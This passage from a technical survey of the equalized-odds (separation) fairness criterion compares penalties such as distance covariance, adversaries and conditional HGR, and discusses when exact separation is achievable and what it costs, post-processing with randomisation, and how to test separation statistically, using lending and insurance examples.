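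*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses DC for separation by computing it within each class of the true label and taking a weighted average. Here R is the set of features that a network computes before its final prediction, not the prediction itself. If these features satisfy separation, so does any prediction based on them alone, including one from a classifier trained later.

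For imperfect features, Shi and colleagues prove a bound. With two groups that make up shares p and q of a class, the gap in the new classifier's average output within that class is at most

M/(2pq) · √DC,

where M measures how sharply the output can change with the features. The bound applies to classifiers in a certain family of smooth functions, and a threshold decision adds an error term. For yes-or-no variables coded 0 and 1, √DC/(2pq) is exactly the approval gap. Among the altered lender's repayers, √DC is 0.089 and 2pq is 0.444, which gives the gap of 0.20.

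The estimator gives rare classes very little weight. It averages over all sets of four people with the same label, so each class counts in proportion to the fourth power of its frequency. On Adult, about a quarter of people are high earners, and their class gets about 1.2% of the weight. A class containing 1% of cases, such as fraudulent transactions, would get about a hundred-millionth. The penalty is still zero only under separation, but in practice it hardly protects rare classes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss equal weights as an alternative, but the guarantee for equal weights also weakens, in a different way, when any class is rare.

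Distance covariance also depends on scale. Halving all the features halves it without removing any information, since the classifier can double its weights to compensate. The training objective discourages shrinking the features by rewarding distance covariance between the features and the label, which would shrink too.

Shi and colleagues tested the penalty on tables, text and images. For yes-or-no labels, their measure of separation combines the gaps in true positive and true negative rates. For labels with more than two classes, it includes only the rates of correct prediction, so a value of zero doesn't guarantee separation.

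| Dataset (label; attribute) | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty | Gap with a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income; gender) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Bank (opens a deposit; age) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| BIOS (occupation; gender) | 15.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| MOJI (sentiment; dialect) | 39.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| CelebA (wavy hair; gender) | 29.1 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The improvement was large on text and images, and most of it remained when a new classifier, trained with no fairness penalty, replaced the original. The penalty made little difference on Adult and Bank. The low weight on the rarer class may partly explain this, though the gaps were small to begin with.

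The method's advantage over other methods is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that the method ranked first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons, but those include accuracy and a measure of demographic parity, and the researchers also used both fairness measures to choose the settings. On the measure of separation, the method came first in only two of the eight main tests. Some competitors also look badly tuned. Four were about 60% accurate on Bank, where predicting that nobody opens a deposit would be right about 88% of the time.

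On BIOS with the same settings, applying the penalty to the output instead of the features reduced the gap from 9.0 to 5.1 points but lowered accuracy from 78% to 65%.

### Adversaries that predict the attribute

An adversary is a second model that learns to guess A, while the main model learns to make the guess harder. For separation, the adversary should receive both Ŷ and Y. If it outputs probabilities and training scores them by log loss, the lowest expected loss it can reach is

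H(A|Ŷ,Y) = H(A|Y) − I(Ŷ;A|Y).

H(A|Y) depends only on the data, so raising the best adversary's loss is the same as lowering conditional mutual information. A suboptimal adversary makes the violation look smaller than it is, while the plug-in estimate usually makes it look larger.

For a continuous attribute such as age, log loss requires the adversary to model a whole distribution, so squared error is a tempting substitute. The best guess is then the mean, E[A|Ŷ,Y], and its expected error is

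E[Var(A|Y)] − E[ (E[A|Ŷ,Y] − E[A|Y])² ].

The main model can influence only the second term, which is zero whenever the average age is the same for every prediction within a stratum. The rest of the age distribution can still differ between predictions. For example, if the insurer whose premiums are proportional to A² has drivers whose ages are spread symmetrically around 0 at every claims cost, the adversary's best guess is always 0. The penalty then detects no violation, although conditional HGR is 1.

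With only two groups, the mean of A determines its distribution, so squared error enforces separation. For other attributes, an analyst could ask the adversary to predict A² as well, or several functions of A. HGR extends this to all functions of A. Within a stratum, squared HGR is the largest share of variance that the prediction can explain in any function of A, so the networks that estimate it are also trained to find the function that is easiest to predict.

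Experimental results for adversaries depend on what the adversary sees. In Xu's experiments, the method labelled "adversarial" guesses the group from the network's internal features without seeing the label, which pushes the features towards demographic parity instead of separation. With a yes-or-no label and unequal base rates, only a prediction that is independent of the label can satisfy both criteria. When the gap on COMPAS was kept within one point, this method's predictions were no better than chance. A fairer test is Xu's version of FR-Train, whose adversary sees both the predicted probabilities and the label. Its AUC on Bank was also near chance at the one-point limit, at 0.507, but reached 0.909 at two points, just below the 0.914 of Xu's penalty. Xu calls it a strong baseline on a larger version of the ACS data, with 576,000 people.

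An adversarial method also did well in Shi and colleagues' tests. CFair-EO, which compares groups within each class, had a smaller gap than the distance-covariance penalty on both Bank (1.7 against 2.3) and BIOS (8.9 against 9.0).

### Telling real attributes from random ones

Instead of guessing the attribute, a second network can receive it and judge whether it belongs with the prediction. This is the approach of Sohn, Song and Lin (2024), in *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes*, who later developed the data-altering map. For each person, the algorithm

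1. forms the real triple (Ŷ, A, Y);
2. forms a fake triple (Ŷ, A′, Y), where A′ is the attribute of someone picked at random from the whole dataset;
3. trains a network D, with output between 0 and 1, to give high values to real triples and low values to fake ones.

The penalty is the highest value that D can reach of

E[log D(Ŷ,A,Y)] + E[β(A′,Y) · log(1 − D(Ŷ,A′,Y))].

The weight β is needed because A′ ignores the label. In the loan example, group a makes up half of all applicants but two thirds of repayers, so fake triples contain too few repayers from group a. Setting

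β(a,y) = P(a,y) / (P(a)·P(y))

corrects this, with a weight of 1.33 for repayers in group a and 0.67 for those in group b. The weighted fakes then follow the distribution P(ŷ|y)·P(a,y), which matches the real triples exactly when separation holds. Apart from a constant, the penalty is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. With discrete variables, β comes straight from counts. Otherwise, Sohn and colleagues train another network to estimate it.

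They found that the method still worked fairly well when the estimate of β was poor. This has a mathematical explanation. For a given group and label, the best D makes the penalty an average of a strictly convex function of the ratio P(ŷ|a,y)/P(ŷ|y), and that ratio always averages 1. By Jensen's inequality, for any positive β, the penalty is therefore lowest when the ratio equals 1 for every prediction, which is separation. A wrong β changes the minimum value and how much weight each group gets, but separation still minimizes the penalty.

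This argument assumes a perfect D. In practice, a poorly trained network misses violations, as it does in adversarial methods. The method's main advantage is that A and Y can be discrete, continuous or a mixture. Among the neural-network methods that Sohn and colleagues list, only the Soft-HGR penalty of Lee and colleagues is equally general.

### How the measures compare with conditional HGR

The measures differ most when a dependence is strong but affects few people. Suppose one person in 1,000 in a stratum of repayers belongs to a minority group, and the lender refuses everyone in that group and nobody else. The third column below gives each measure's value for this stratum, assuming no estimation error and yes-or-no variables coded 0 and 1.

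| Measure | Scale | Rare refusals | Types of A and Y | Inner maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional HGR | 0 to 1 | 1 | Any | Yes with networks, no with a density grid |
| Conditional mutual information (plug-in) | 0 to H(A\|Y) | 0.008 nats | Both discrete | No |
| CIRCE | Depends on kernels | Below 0.002 (square root) | Any | No, but one regression before training |
| Distance covariance | Depends on units | 0.002 (square root) | Any A, discrete Y | No |
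| Adversary, log loss | Same as mutual information | 0.008 nats | Any, if it can model A's distribution | Yes |
| Adversary, squared error | Depends on units | 0.001 | Detects only differences in the mean of A | Yes |
| Random sampler | 0 to 0.69 nats | 0.001 nats | Any | Yes |

HGR is 1 because it divides each function by its standard deviation. An indicator for one person in a thousand then takes the value 31.6 for that person, which makes up for the rarity. Xu uses a similar example to argue against correlation, since no bound based on mutual information can control functions that grow so large. The example can equally support HGR, because a model trained with one of the other measures could keep refusing the whole minority and incur almost no penalty.

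This sensitivity makes HGR harder to estimate. In a sample of 1,000 repayers, the minority would be a single person, and if that person were refused by chance, HGR would also be 1. The other measures would barely change. Normalisation is useful in practice because a conditional HGR of 0.1 means the same thing in any unit of measurement, whereas an analyst who uses distance covariance or a kernel has to choose λ again after rescaling the variables.

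### Head-to-head results

Neither Xu nor Shi and colleagues included HGR in their experiments. A direct comparison does appear in Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, but it uses each measure to enforce demographic parity instead of separation. Their own penalty is the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between the distributions of scores in two groups, p and q:

−log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² · ∫q²) ].

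This measure is zero exactly when p and q are equal, and a kernel formula estimates it from pairs of people. The comparison used the Adult dataset, with gender as the attribute. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Penalty | Accuracy | AUC | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 90.8 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| HGR (networks) | 80.1 | 84.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
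| Distance covariance | 82.3 | 85.4 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 85.4 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 90.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

HGR had the lowest accuracy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the noisy training of its networks. The table gives only one setting of λ for each method, so it can't show whether HGR would also be less accurate at an equal level of fairness. The last column measures equal opportunity. None of these penalties targets it, and two of them made it worse.

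The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty gave the smallest gap in true positive rates, but this doesn't mean that it achieved separation. In another test of this penalty on the same dataset, the average scores of high-earning men and women still differed by about 15 points, while under separation they would be equal. Liu and colleagues define an equal-opportunity version of their objective, which compares the score distributions only among people with a positive label. Adding the same term for people with a negative label would make it a penalty for separation.

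## Can a useful predictor satisfy separation exactly, and what does it cost?

A fairness penalty usually reduces a violation of separation without removing it. Perfect predictors and useless ones both satisfy separation exactly, but most real models are informative and imperfect. Whether such a model can satisfy it exactly depends on the data, the number of label values, and whether the model may use random numbers.

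### Linear predictors and the shape of the noise

Tang and Zhang begin with a linear model:

X = qA + E_X, H = bA + E_H, Y = cX + dH + E_Y.

H is an unmeasured factor, and A and the three noise terms are independent of one another. The part of the label that neither A nor X explains is E = E_Y + dE_H. A linear predictor has the form αA + βX. Tang and Zhang prove that no linear predictor with β ≠ 0 satisfies separation if X affects Y, A and Y are dependent, and E_X and E have smooth, positive densities, at most one of which is normal.

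The proof uses the logarithm of the joint density of A, Ŷ and Y. Under separation, this is a function of A and Y plus a function of Ŷ and Y, so its mixed derivative with respect to A and Ŷ is zero everywhere. Only the log densities of E_X and E contain A and Ŷ together, so their contributions to the derivative must cancel. They can cancel at every value of Y only if the log density of E is quadratic, which makes E normal. The log density of E_X must then also be quadratic.

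The insurer whose prediction X − A/2 satisfies separation escapes this result because both of its noise terms are normal. In that case exactly one ratio of coefficients works:

α/β = (bcd·Var(E_X) − q·Var(E)) / (c²·Var(E_X) + Var(E)).

For the insurer, q = c = 1, d = 0 and both variances are 1, so the ratio is −1/2. The attribute itself doesn't have to be normal.

The shape of the noise matters. For drivers of age a with claims cost y, the two noise terms must add up to y − a. If both terms are normal, the expected value of E_X depends on this sum, but its variance given the sum is always 0.5. Subtracting the right multiple of A therefore cancels the shift in expected value, and predictions for drivers with the same claims cost have the same distribution at every age.

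If both noise terms instead have the Laplace density ½e^(−|x|), which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, subtracting half of A still gives drivers with equal claims the same average prediction at every age. But the variance of E_X is 0.5 when y − a is 0 and 1.625 when it is 3. Predictions for drivers with the same claims are therefore more spread out at some ages than at others, and no linear correction can remove this difference.

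Using a nonlinear model doesn't guarantee separation. Tang and Zhang also simulated nonlinear data with normal noise and trained a neural network on it with a fairness penalty. The network's predictions still depended visibly on A within a narrow range of Y.

### Deterministic predictors in general

For any deterministic predictor f(A,X) with discrete features, Tang and Zhang's condition is that

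Σ P(x | a, y), summed over every x with f(a,x) = ŷ,

must be the same in every group, for each label y and prediction ŷ. This is the definition of separation written out for a function of A and X, so it doesn't prove anything impossible. It does show how much a single function has to balance, since the same sets of features must have matching probabilities in every stratum at once.

The income lender can't satisfy separation exactly with a useful deterministic rule. Even if it may treat the groups differently, it can only approve high earners, low earners, both or neither in each group, which gives 16 rules. Of these, only approving everyone and refusing everyone equalise the error rates.

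Tang and Zhang's conclusion that deterministic classifiers generally can't satisfy separation is too strong when the features are continuous. If there are finitely many groups, labels and predicted classes, Lyapunov's 1940 theorem implies that a deterministic rule can match any error rates that a randomised rule achieves. Instead of tossing a coin, a lender could approve applicants whose income in cents is an even number. This rule is technically deterministic, but it uses an irrelevant detail as a source of randomness. The theorem also doesn't cover continuous labels, for which predictions would have to be balanced across groups at infinitely many label values.

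### Matching error rates with a coin flip

The post-processing algorithm of Hardt and colleagues randomly changes some of a trained model's yes-or-no decisions. It needs the joint distribution of decision, group and label to choose its settings, but afterwards it needs only each person's group and original decision.

1. Calculate the model's false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR) in each group.
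2. Work out which pairs of rates each group can reach. If the new rule approves a share p₁ of the people the model approved and a share p₀ of those it refused, the new TPR is p₁·TPR + p₀·(1 − TPR), and the FPR changes in the same way. As p₁ and p₀ vary from 0 to 1, the pairs fill a parallelogram with corners at (0,0), (FPR,TPR), (1−FPR,1−TPR) and (1,1).
3. Find the pairs that lie in every group's parallelogram.
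4. Choose the pair with the lowest expected loss, and set p₁ and p₀ in each group to reach it.

With two groups, this is a linear programme in four probabilities, which standard software solves exactly. For the income lender, with all mistakes equally costly, the solution is:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Original FPR and TPR | 43.8%, 87.5% | 3.6%, 25% |
| High earners approved | 41.6% | 100% |
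| Low earners approved | 0% | 15.2% |
| New FPR and TPR | 18.2%, 36.4% | 18.2%, 36.4% |

Separation now holds exactly, but the lender makes 773 mistakes on its 2,000 applicants instead of 500. Refusing everyone would cause 900 mistakes, so the corrected rule is still modestly useful. Its usefulness also depends on the base rates. In the region that both groups can reach, the TPR rises at most twice as fast as the FPR. If defaulters outnumbered repayers by more than two to one and the achievable TPRs and FPRs stayed the same, refusing everyone would be the best rule that satisfies separation.

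Tang and Zhang prove that for a yes-or-no label, a classifier that is informative in every group can always be post-processed into a useful predictor that satisfies separation. The false and true positive rates that post-processing can achieve in each group form a parallelogram around the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1). These parallelograms all overlap in a region that includes predictors better than chance. If the classifier is uninformative in one group, that group's parallelogram collapses onto the diagonal, and every post-processed predictor that satisfies separation is useless.

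A score offers more choice than a yes-or-no decision because each threshold gives its own pair of true and false positive rates, which is a point on the group's ROC curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds reaches any point on the straight line between their pairs, so each group can reach every point between the diagonal and the upper edge of its curve's convex hull. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is set by the lowest of these edges. The group whose outcomes are hardest to predict therefore limits the rates the lender can achieve for every group.

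In practice, the lender refuses applicants below a lower threshold, approves those above an upper one, and approves those in between at random, with a fixed probability. It doesn't need to randomize if the groups' ROC curves coincide, even if the groups reach the same point at different thresholds. Nor does it need to randomize for equal opportunity if the curves are continuous, because that criterion requires only equal true positive rates.

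### More than two labels

Tang and Zhang state a similar result for continuous variables. They say that if Y depends on A, on X, and on X given A, some randomised predictor satisfies separation and is "non-trivial", meaning that it depends on A and X. Such a predictor isn't guaranteed to be informative about Y. They add that the result extends to labels with several classes.

Neither statement holds in general. Suppose X is a yes-or-no feature and the label has three values. The chance that X = 1 is 20%, 50% and 80% at the first, second and third labels in group a, and 20%, 30% and 80% in group b. To give both groups the same approval rate at the first and third labels, a rule must approve people with the same X at the same rate in both groups. At the second label, the groups' approval rates then differ by 20% of the gap between the rule's approval rates for X = 1 and X = 0, so the rule must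 ignore X to satisfy separation.

The theorem fails in a continuous example. Suppose a device in young drivers' cars measures their claims cost plus normal noise. For older drivers it does the same, except that it can't distinguish costs between €1,000 and €2,000. Older drivers' predictions then have the same distribution throughout that range, and separation requires the same of young drivers' predictions. But averaging over normal noise produces functions so smooth that any that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. The prediction for young drivers therefore can't depend on the device's reading, and the same argument then applies to older drivers.

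The proof fails at its last step, where a function that balances the groups is rescaled so that each person's probabilities add up to one. The rescaling differs from person to person and can destroy the balance. So the guarantee holds for yes-or-no labels, but with more labels, whether a useful predictor exists depends on the data.

### Why training can beat post-processing

When post-processing starts from yes-or-no decisions, it must treat people alike if they share a group and an original decision. Training with all the features can distinguish among them. Tang and Zhang prove that post-processing is equivalent to training with an extra condition: the final decision must be independent of the label given the group and the original decision. Removing this condition can't make the best solution worse, so training without it does at least as well if it finds the best solution.

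Suppose the lender can also see who has savings, which helps predict repayment only in group a. Of the 700 high earners there, 350 have savings and 300 of those repay, while 225 of the 350 without savings repay. Most people repay whether or not they have savings, so the most accurate yes-or-no decision is still to approve all 700. Post-processing that decision to satisfy separation still leads to 773 mistakes. A model trained under separation can approve only savers in group a, which leads to 728 mistakes.

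Hardt and colleagues prove that post-processing can still be optimal when it is applied to the best possible score, P(Y=1 | X,A). Once we know this score and the group, the features reveal nothing more about a yes-or-no label, so a rule that uses only the score and the group can match the error rates of any other rule. In the example, the score is 86% for savers and 64% for the other high earners in group a. Post-processing this score also gives 728 mistakes, so the loss comes from rounding the score to a decision before post-processing.

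If the score is only approximately right, Hardt and colleagues show that the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest error in the score's distribution within any combination of group and label, for losses of at most 1. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cite constructed cases in which post-processing does worse because the available models can't represent the best score.

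Post-processing does better in tests on real data than the theory might suggest. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compares more than 11,000 trained models on 11 tasks. On every task, post-processing the most accurate model could achieve any of the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. Xian and Zhao found that methods applied during training sometimes reached higher accuracy, but in most cases could not reduce violations as far. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimisation, since adversarial training is unstable and other methods require training many models. The theorem assumes that training finds the best solution, which often doesn't happen in practice.

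### The objection to coin flips

Under the corrected income rule, two high earners in group a with identical records can get different answers. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, give strange examples from US credit scores from 2003. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although those with 25 were 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 3% more likely to default than one with 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant had.

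Small and colleagues replace the flat 50% with a curve that rises continuously with the score and keeps the error rates equal. In case studies of credit scoring and COMPAS, this treated people with similar scores more alike while preserving group fairness and accuracy. But two applicants with the same score can still get different answers.

One defence of randomised decisions is that people who receive different decisions had the same chance beforehand, as in a fair lottery. A fixed threshold also treats similar people differently, since it approves one person and refuses another whose score is slightly lower. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proposes drawing the threshold at random from a spread-out distribution, so that the chance of approval changes gradually with the score.

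The lottery defence works only within a group. In the income example, a high earner has a 41.6% chance of approval in group a and a 100% chance in group b, although both have the same 75% chance of repaying. Smoother randomisation can't fix this, because separation requires approval chances to differ between groups when using the same chances at each income would give the groups different error rates.

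Randomness can also give the same person inconsistent decisions on repeated attempts, as Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) note in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*. A high earner in group a who applied three times would have an 80% chance of at least one approval. The lender could prevent this by drawing one random number per person and reusing it. Tang and Zhang warn that someone could also misuse a randomised system to make its decisions deterministic and generally unfair. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend criteria that consider individuals as well as groups.

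Xian and Zhao suggest the simpler option of using a deterministic rule and tolerating a small violation of separation. The drawback may be small if the score is fine-grained. This doesn't work for the income lender, because its deterministic rules are either useless or far from satisfying separation.

### The price of separation in bits

Counting mistakes measures the loss for one kind of decision. Xu measures it in bits, using the chain-rule identity I(Ŷ;(Y,A)) = I(Ŷ;Y) + I(Ŷ;A|Y), which splits the prediction's total information about the label and group into utility and violation. For the income lender, post-processing reduces the violation from 0.229 bits to 0 and the utility from 0.181 bits to 0.030. The total falls from 0.41 to 0.03, so the removed violation didn't become utility. Xu calls the identity a budget because the data limit each part. Utility can't exceed I((X,A);Y), the information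 about the label in the features and group together. With a discrete attribute, the violation can't exceed H(A|Y), the uncertainty about the group that remains once the label is known. The identity alone doesn't force a trade-off, since a better predictor can increase utility without adding any violation.

The frontier shows the highest utility available at each permitted level of violation. With deterministic predictors, it may not be concave and can jump. Xu proves that randomising between predictors makes it concave, and that mixing two predictors can get arbitrarily close to any point on it. As in Benger and Ligett's mixtures, the output must reveal which predictor was used. Using the original income rule for a random half of applicants and the corrected rule for the rest then gives the average of the two rules' utilities, 0.106 bits, and of their violations, 0.115. Hiding which rule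 was used could lower these numbers but not raise them.

On a concave frontier, each further cut in the violation reduces utility by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size, so the last steps towards exact separation lose at least as much utility as any earlier ones. Xu found that utility fell particularly sharply as the violation approached zero on the Bank data.

For the trade-off to be strict, Xu needs three conditions:

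- The features satisfy separation themselves, X ⊥ A | Y.
- The label and the attribute overlap, so that no range of label values is confined to some groups.
- The attribute adds usable information about the label beyond what the features provide.

Under the first two, a predictor that satisfies separation exactly can match the utility of the best predictor that uses X alone, but not exceed it. The third means that a predictor that also uses A can achieve higher utility, but only by violating separation.

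Suppose the original lender's approve-or-refuse signal is the only feature. The signal satisfies separation and carries 0.275 bits about repayment. A score based on both the signal and the group carries 0.318 bits, because a repayer is more likely to come from group a. Under separation, the lender can't use that fact and loses 0.043 bits. Yet the lender makes 400 mistakes either way, since knowing the group never moves an applicant's chance of repayment across 50%. Losing information therefore doesn't always make decisions worse. Similarly, *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) describes distributions on which the most accurate classifier already satisfies equal opportunity.

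The first condition excludes most practical cases, including the income lender and the insurer, whose features reveal the group even within a stratum. Separation can still reduce their utility. For example, changing the insurer's prediction from X to X − A/2 lowers its utility from 0.79 to 0.66 bits. Xu's theorem gives no lower bound on the loss in such cases.

The overlap condition excludes cases where the label reveals the group. In the extreme case Y = A, predicting the label from the group is perfectly accurate and satisfies separation, however uninformative X is. The third condition excludes cases where the features already determine the label, so using A cannot improve the prediction.

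### Optimal predictors and their guarantees

Xian and Zhao give the most accurate classifier under separation for any finite number of groups and labels, whether or not the model can see A when it predicts. For a person with features x, it chooses the class ŷ that minimises

P(Y≠ŷ | x) + Σ P(A=a, Y=y | x) · w(ŷ,a,y).

The first term is the chance of a mistake. The second adds or subtracts an amount that depends on how likely the person is to belong to each combination of group and label. A linear programme finds the weights w for a chosen tolerance α, the largest permitted difference between groups in any error rate. If two classes can tie, the method breaks the tie by adding a tiny random number, which serves as the coin flip.

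The guarantees depend on how good the two estimated probabilities are. Errors in the estimated chance of a mistake reduce accuracy by at most their average total size and don't affect fairness. Errors in the group probabilities can affect both, but the violation stays within α if those probabilities are calibrated in a suitably strong sense. With a finite sample of N people, the violation can exceed α by an amount that shrinks with 1/√N but grows as the rarest combination of group and label becomes rarer. The bounds on lost accuracy become looser as α approaches zero, and at zero they guarantee almost nothing unless the estimates are perfect.

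The method scales to fairly large problems, such as predicting 28 occupations with two genders, which requires 3,136 constraints. But the lender must solve the programme again to adjust the thresholds later, for instance to approve more people in a good year.

Guarantees are easier to obtain for equal opportunity than for separation. With two groups, equal opportunity imposes one equation on two thresholds, so one can still be chosen for accuracy, whereas separation imposes two equations and leaves neither free. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) accordingly writes the best classifiers for equal opportunity, or for equal false positive rates alone, as one threshold per group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) handles several protected attributes by adjusting each person's threshold according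 to their likely groups. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) controls violations of equal opportunity from a finite sample without assumptions about the data distribution.

A developer can also estimate the lowest achievable error without building the best classifier. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) does this using only each person's group and probability of a positive label. They estimate the thresholds from half the sample and the resulting error and fairness violation from the other half, and prove that the estimates converge to the true values. Comparing a model with this limit shows how much of its inaccuracy is unavoidable given the fairness requirement and how much comes from poor training. The method covers demographic parity and equal opportunity, but not full separation.

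For continuous labels, the strongest results concern criteria other than separation. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) shows that post-processing an ordinary regression can achieve the best possible worst-case error rate under demographic parity. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives an explicit formula for the best predictor whose distribution is the same across groups at each value of a known variable V. The formula aligns the groups' predictions separately at each value of V. An insurer can't use it for separation, because V would then be each driver's claims cost, which the insurer doesn't know when it makes the prediction.

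For regression, Tang and Zhang give a neural network a random number as an extra input and train it with a kernel penalty for conditional dependence. On simulated data and on Communities and Crime, its predictions came closer to separation than those of a deterministic network. Adding independent noise to a finished linear prediction gave no such improvement, so the network has to learn how to use the random number. Unlike Xian and Zhao's classifier, this method comes with no guarantee that it finds the most accurate predictor, or even that a predictor satisfying separation exists.

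## How can data show that separation holds or fails?

A low fairness penalty at the end of training is weak evidence that a model satisfies separation, because training selects the model partly for a low penalty on the same data. Suppose a lender sets a separate threshold for each group so that it approves exactly 80% of the repayers in its training data, which contain 50 repayers from each group. The measured gap is zero, but an approval rate estimated from 50 people has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the true gap will typically be about 6 points. Stronger evidence has to come from people whose data the lender did not use to train the model or choose its settings.

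Even perfect evidence that separation holds wouldn't show that a model is fair. Hardt and colleagues regard their criterion as a way to measure unfairness rather than to prove fairness.

### Chance produces apparent violations

Conditional HGR can't be negative, so chance differences between groups push its estimate up and never cancel out. Suppose a model satisfies separation exactly, and in every stratum half the people belong to each group and the model approves half. In a stratum of n people, the squared HGR in the sample then averages 1/(n − 1), although its true value is 0. With 2,000 people in total, an auditor would find these values on average:

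| Strata | People in each | Mean of the stratum HGRs | Largest stratum HGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.92 |

The model is equally fair in every row, but with 200 strata it appears to violate separation more than the altered lender, whose true mean was 0.107.

If the label has only a few values, the auditor can measure the effect of chance by repeatedly shuffling group membership among the people in each stratum and recalculating HGR. If separation holds, the real arrangement is statistically equivalent to another shuffle, so its HGR has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. This controls false alarms at any sample size, but the test can still miss real violations. The altered lender's HGR among repayers is 0.213. With 900 repayers, that is 6.4 times the standard deviation expected from chance alone. With 90 repayers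 it is 2.0 times, and with 30 it is 1.2 times, which the test would usually miss.

### Continuous labels have no universal test

When the label is a claims cost, almost every stratum contains only one driver, so shuffling drivers within strata changes nothing. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that this problem has no general solution. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for every continuous distribution that satisfies separation, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting a violation, however severe the violation and however large the sample.

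The proof encodes one variable in the label. For example, an insurer's premiums might depend on age even among drivers with the same claims cost, which is the label here. Changing each driver's cost by less than a billionth of a cent is enough to encode the driver's age in its distant decimal places. A test that flags the original data will almost always flag the altered data too, because the numbers are nearly identical. But the altered cost determines the driver's age, so age can't vary among drivers with the same cost, and separation holds. Flagging the altered data is therefore a false alarm, and a test that avoids false alarms on all such distributions can't flag the original violation either. The full proof also adds a little noise to keep the variables continuous.

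An auditor wouldn't expect claims costs to encode drivers' ages, but can rule it out only by assumption. Restricting the variables to a fixed range doesn't help. Shah and Peters construct a violation that stays a fixed distance from every distribution that satisfies separation, and the theorem covers it too, so close resemblance to such distributions doesn't fully explain the problem. The theorem also holds when the prediction and the attribute are discrete, as long as the label is continuous. Demographic parity doesn't have this difficulty, because an auditor can test it by shuffling ages among all drivers.

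### Assumptions that make a test possible

Shah and Peters also propose a test, the generalised covariance measure, that works if averages change smoothly enough with the label. For separation, an auditor would

1. fit a regression that predicts Ŷ from Y, and subtract its output from each person's Ŷ;
2. do the same for A;
3. multiply each person's two remainders, giving a product R;
4. calculate T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R).

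If separation holds and both regressions are accurate enough, T is approximately standard normal in large samples, so |T| exceeds 1.96 only about 5% of the time. "Accurate enough" means that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, which holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n. With a single continuous label, standard methods achieve this if the average premium and the average age can change by only a limited amount per euro of claims cost. The hidden-digit distribution violates this assumption because average age jumps between costs that differ by a tiny fraction of a cent. The test also needs mild limits on extreme remainders.

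An insurer can judge this assumption better than one about the whole joint distribution. But T measures only the average covariance within strata, so it misses both premiums proportional to A² when ages are spread symmetrically at each level of cost and Hamman and Dutta's second hiring model. To catch more violations, an auditor can choose several transformations in advance, such as A² or A multiplied by the label, and test whether the largest |T| exceeds what chance would produce.

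Testing the remainders for every kind of dependence can cause false alarms. If premiums and ages both vary more among drivers with high claims, large remainders in one will tend to accompany large remainders in the other, even when separation holds.

### What wide bins do to a test

Many auditors would instead divide a continuous label into bins. Claims cost still varies within a bin, so, as in training, premiums and ages can be correlated there even when separation holds.

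Suppose an auditor examines the prediction X − A/2 from the normal example, which satisfies separation. The auditor subtracts each bin's average prediction and average age, and then tests whether the remainders are correlated. The test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The actual rates are approximately:

| Bin width | 2,000 drivers | 20,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Two bins, split at the average cost | Over 99% | Over 99% |
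| 1 standard deviation | 85% | Over 99% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 12% | 71% |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 5% | 10% |

More data makes the problem worse because the noise shrinks while the spurious correlation stays the same, so bins that suit a small audit can be too wide for a large one. Halving the bin width is a useful check. The spurious correlation is roughly proportional to the square of the width, so it should fall to about a quarter, while a real violation would barely change. Subtracting regressions on the exact cost, as in the test above, avoids the problem if the regressions are accurate.

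### Comparing real attributes with artificial ones

Another approach creates data that satisfy separation and compares the real data with them. *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) gives each person an artificial attribute Ã, drawn from P(A|Y) without using the prediction. In the loan example, each repayer would be assigned to group a with probability two-thirds, and each defaulter with probability 36.4%. The triple (Ŷ,Ã,Y) satisfies separation by construction. The real triple (Ŷ,A,Y) has the same distribution exactly when the model satisfies separation.

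Their "fair dummies" test uses held-out data:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a model to predict Ŷ from A and Y.
3. On the second part, measure this model's mean squared error, t.
4. Replace the real attributes in the second part with artificial ones, measure the error again, and repeat this K times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of artificial errors no higher than t) / (K + 1).

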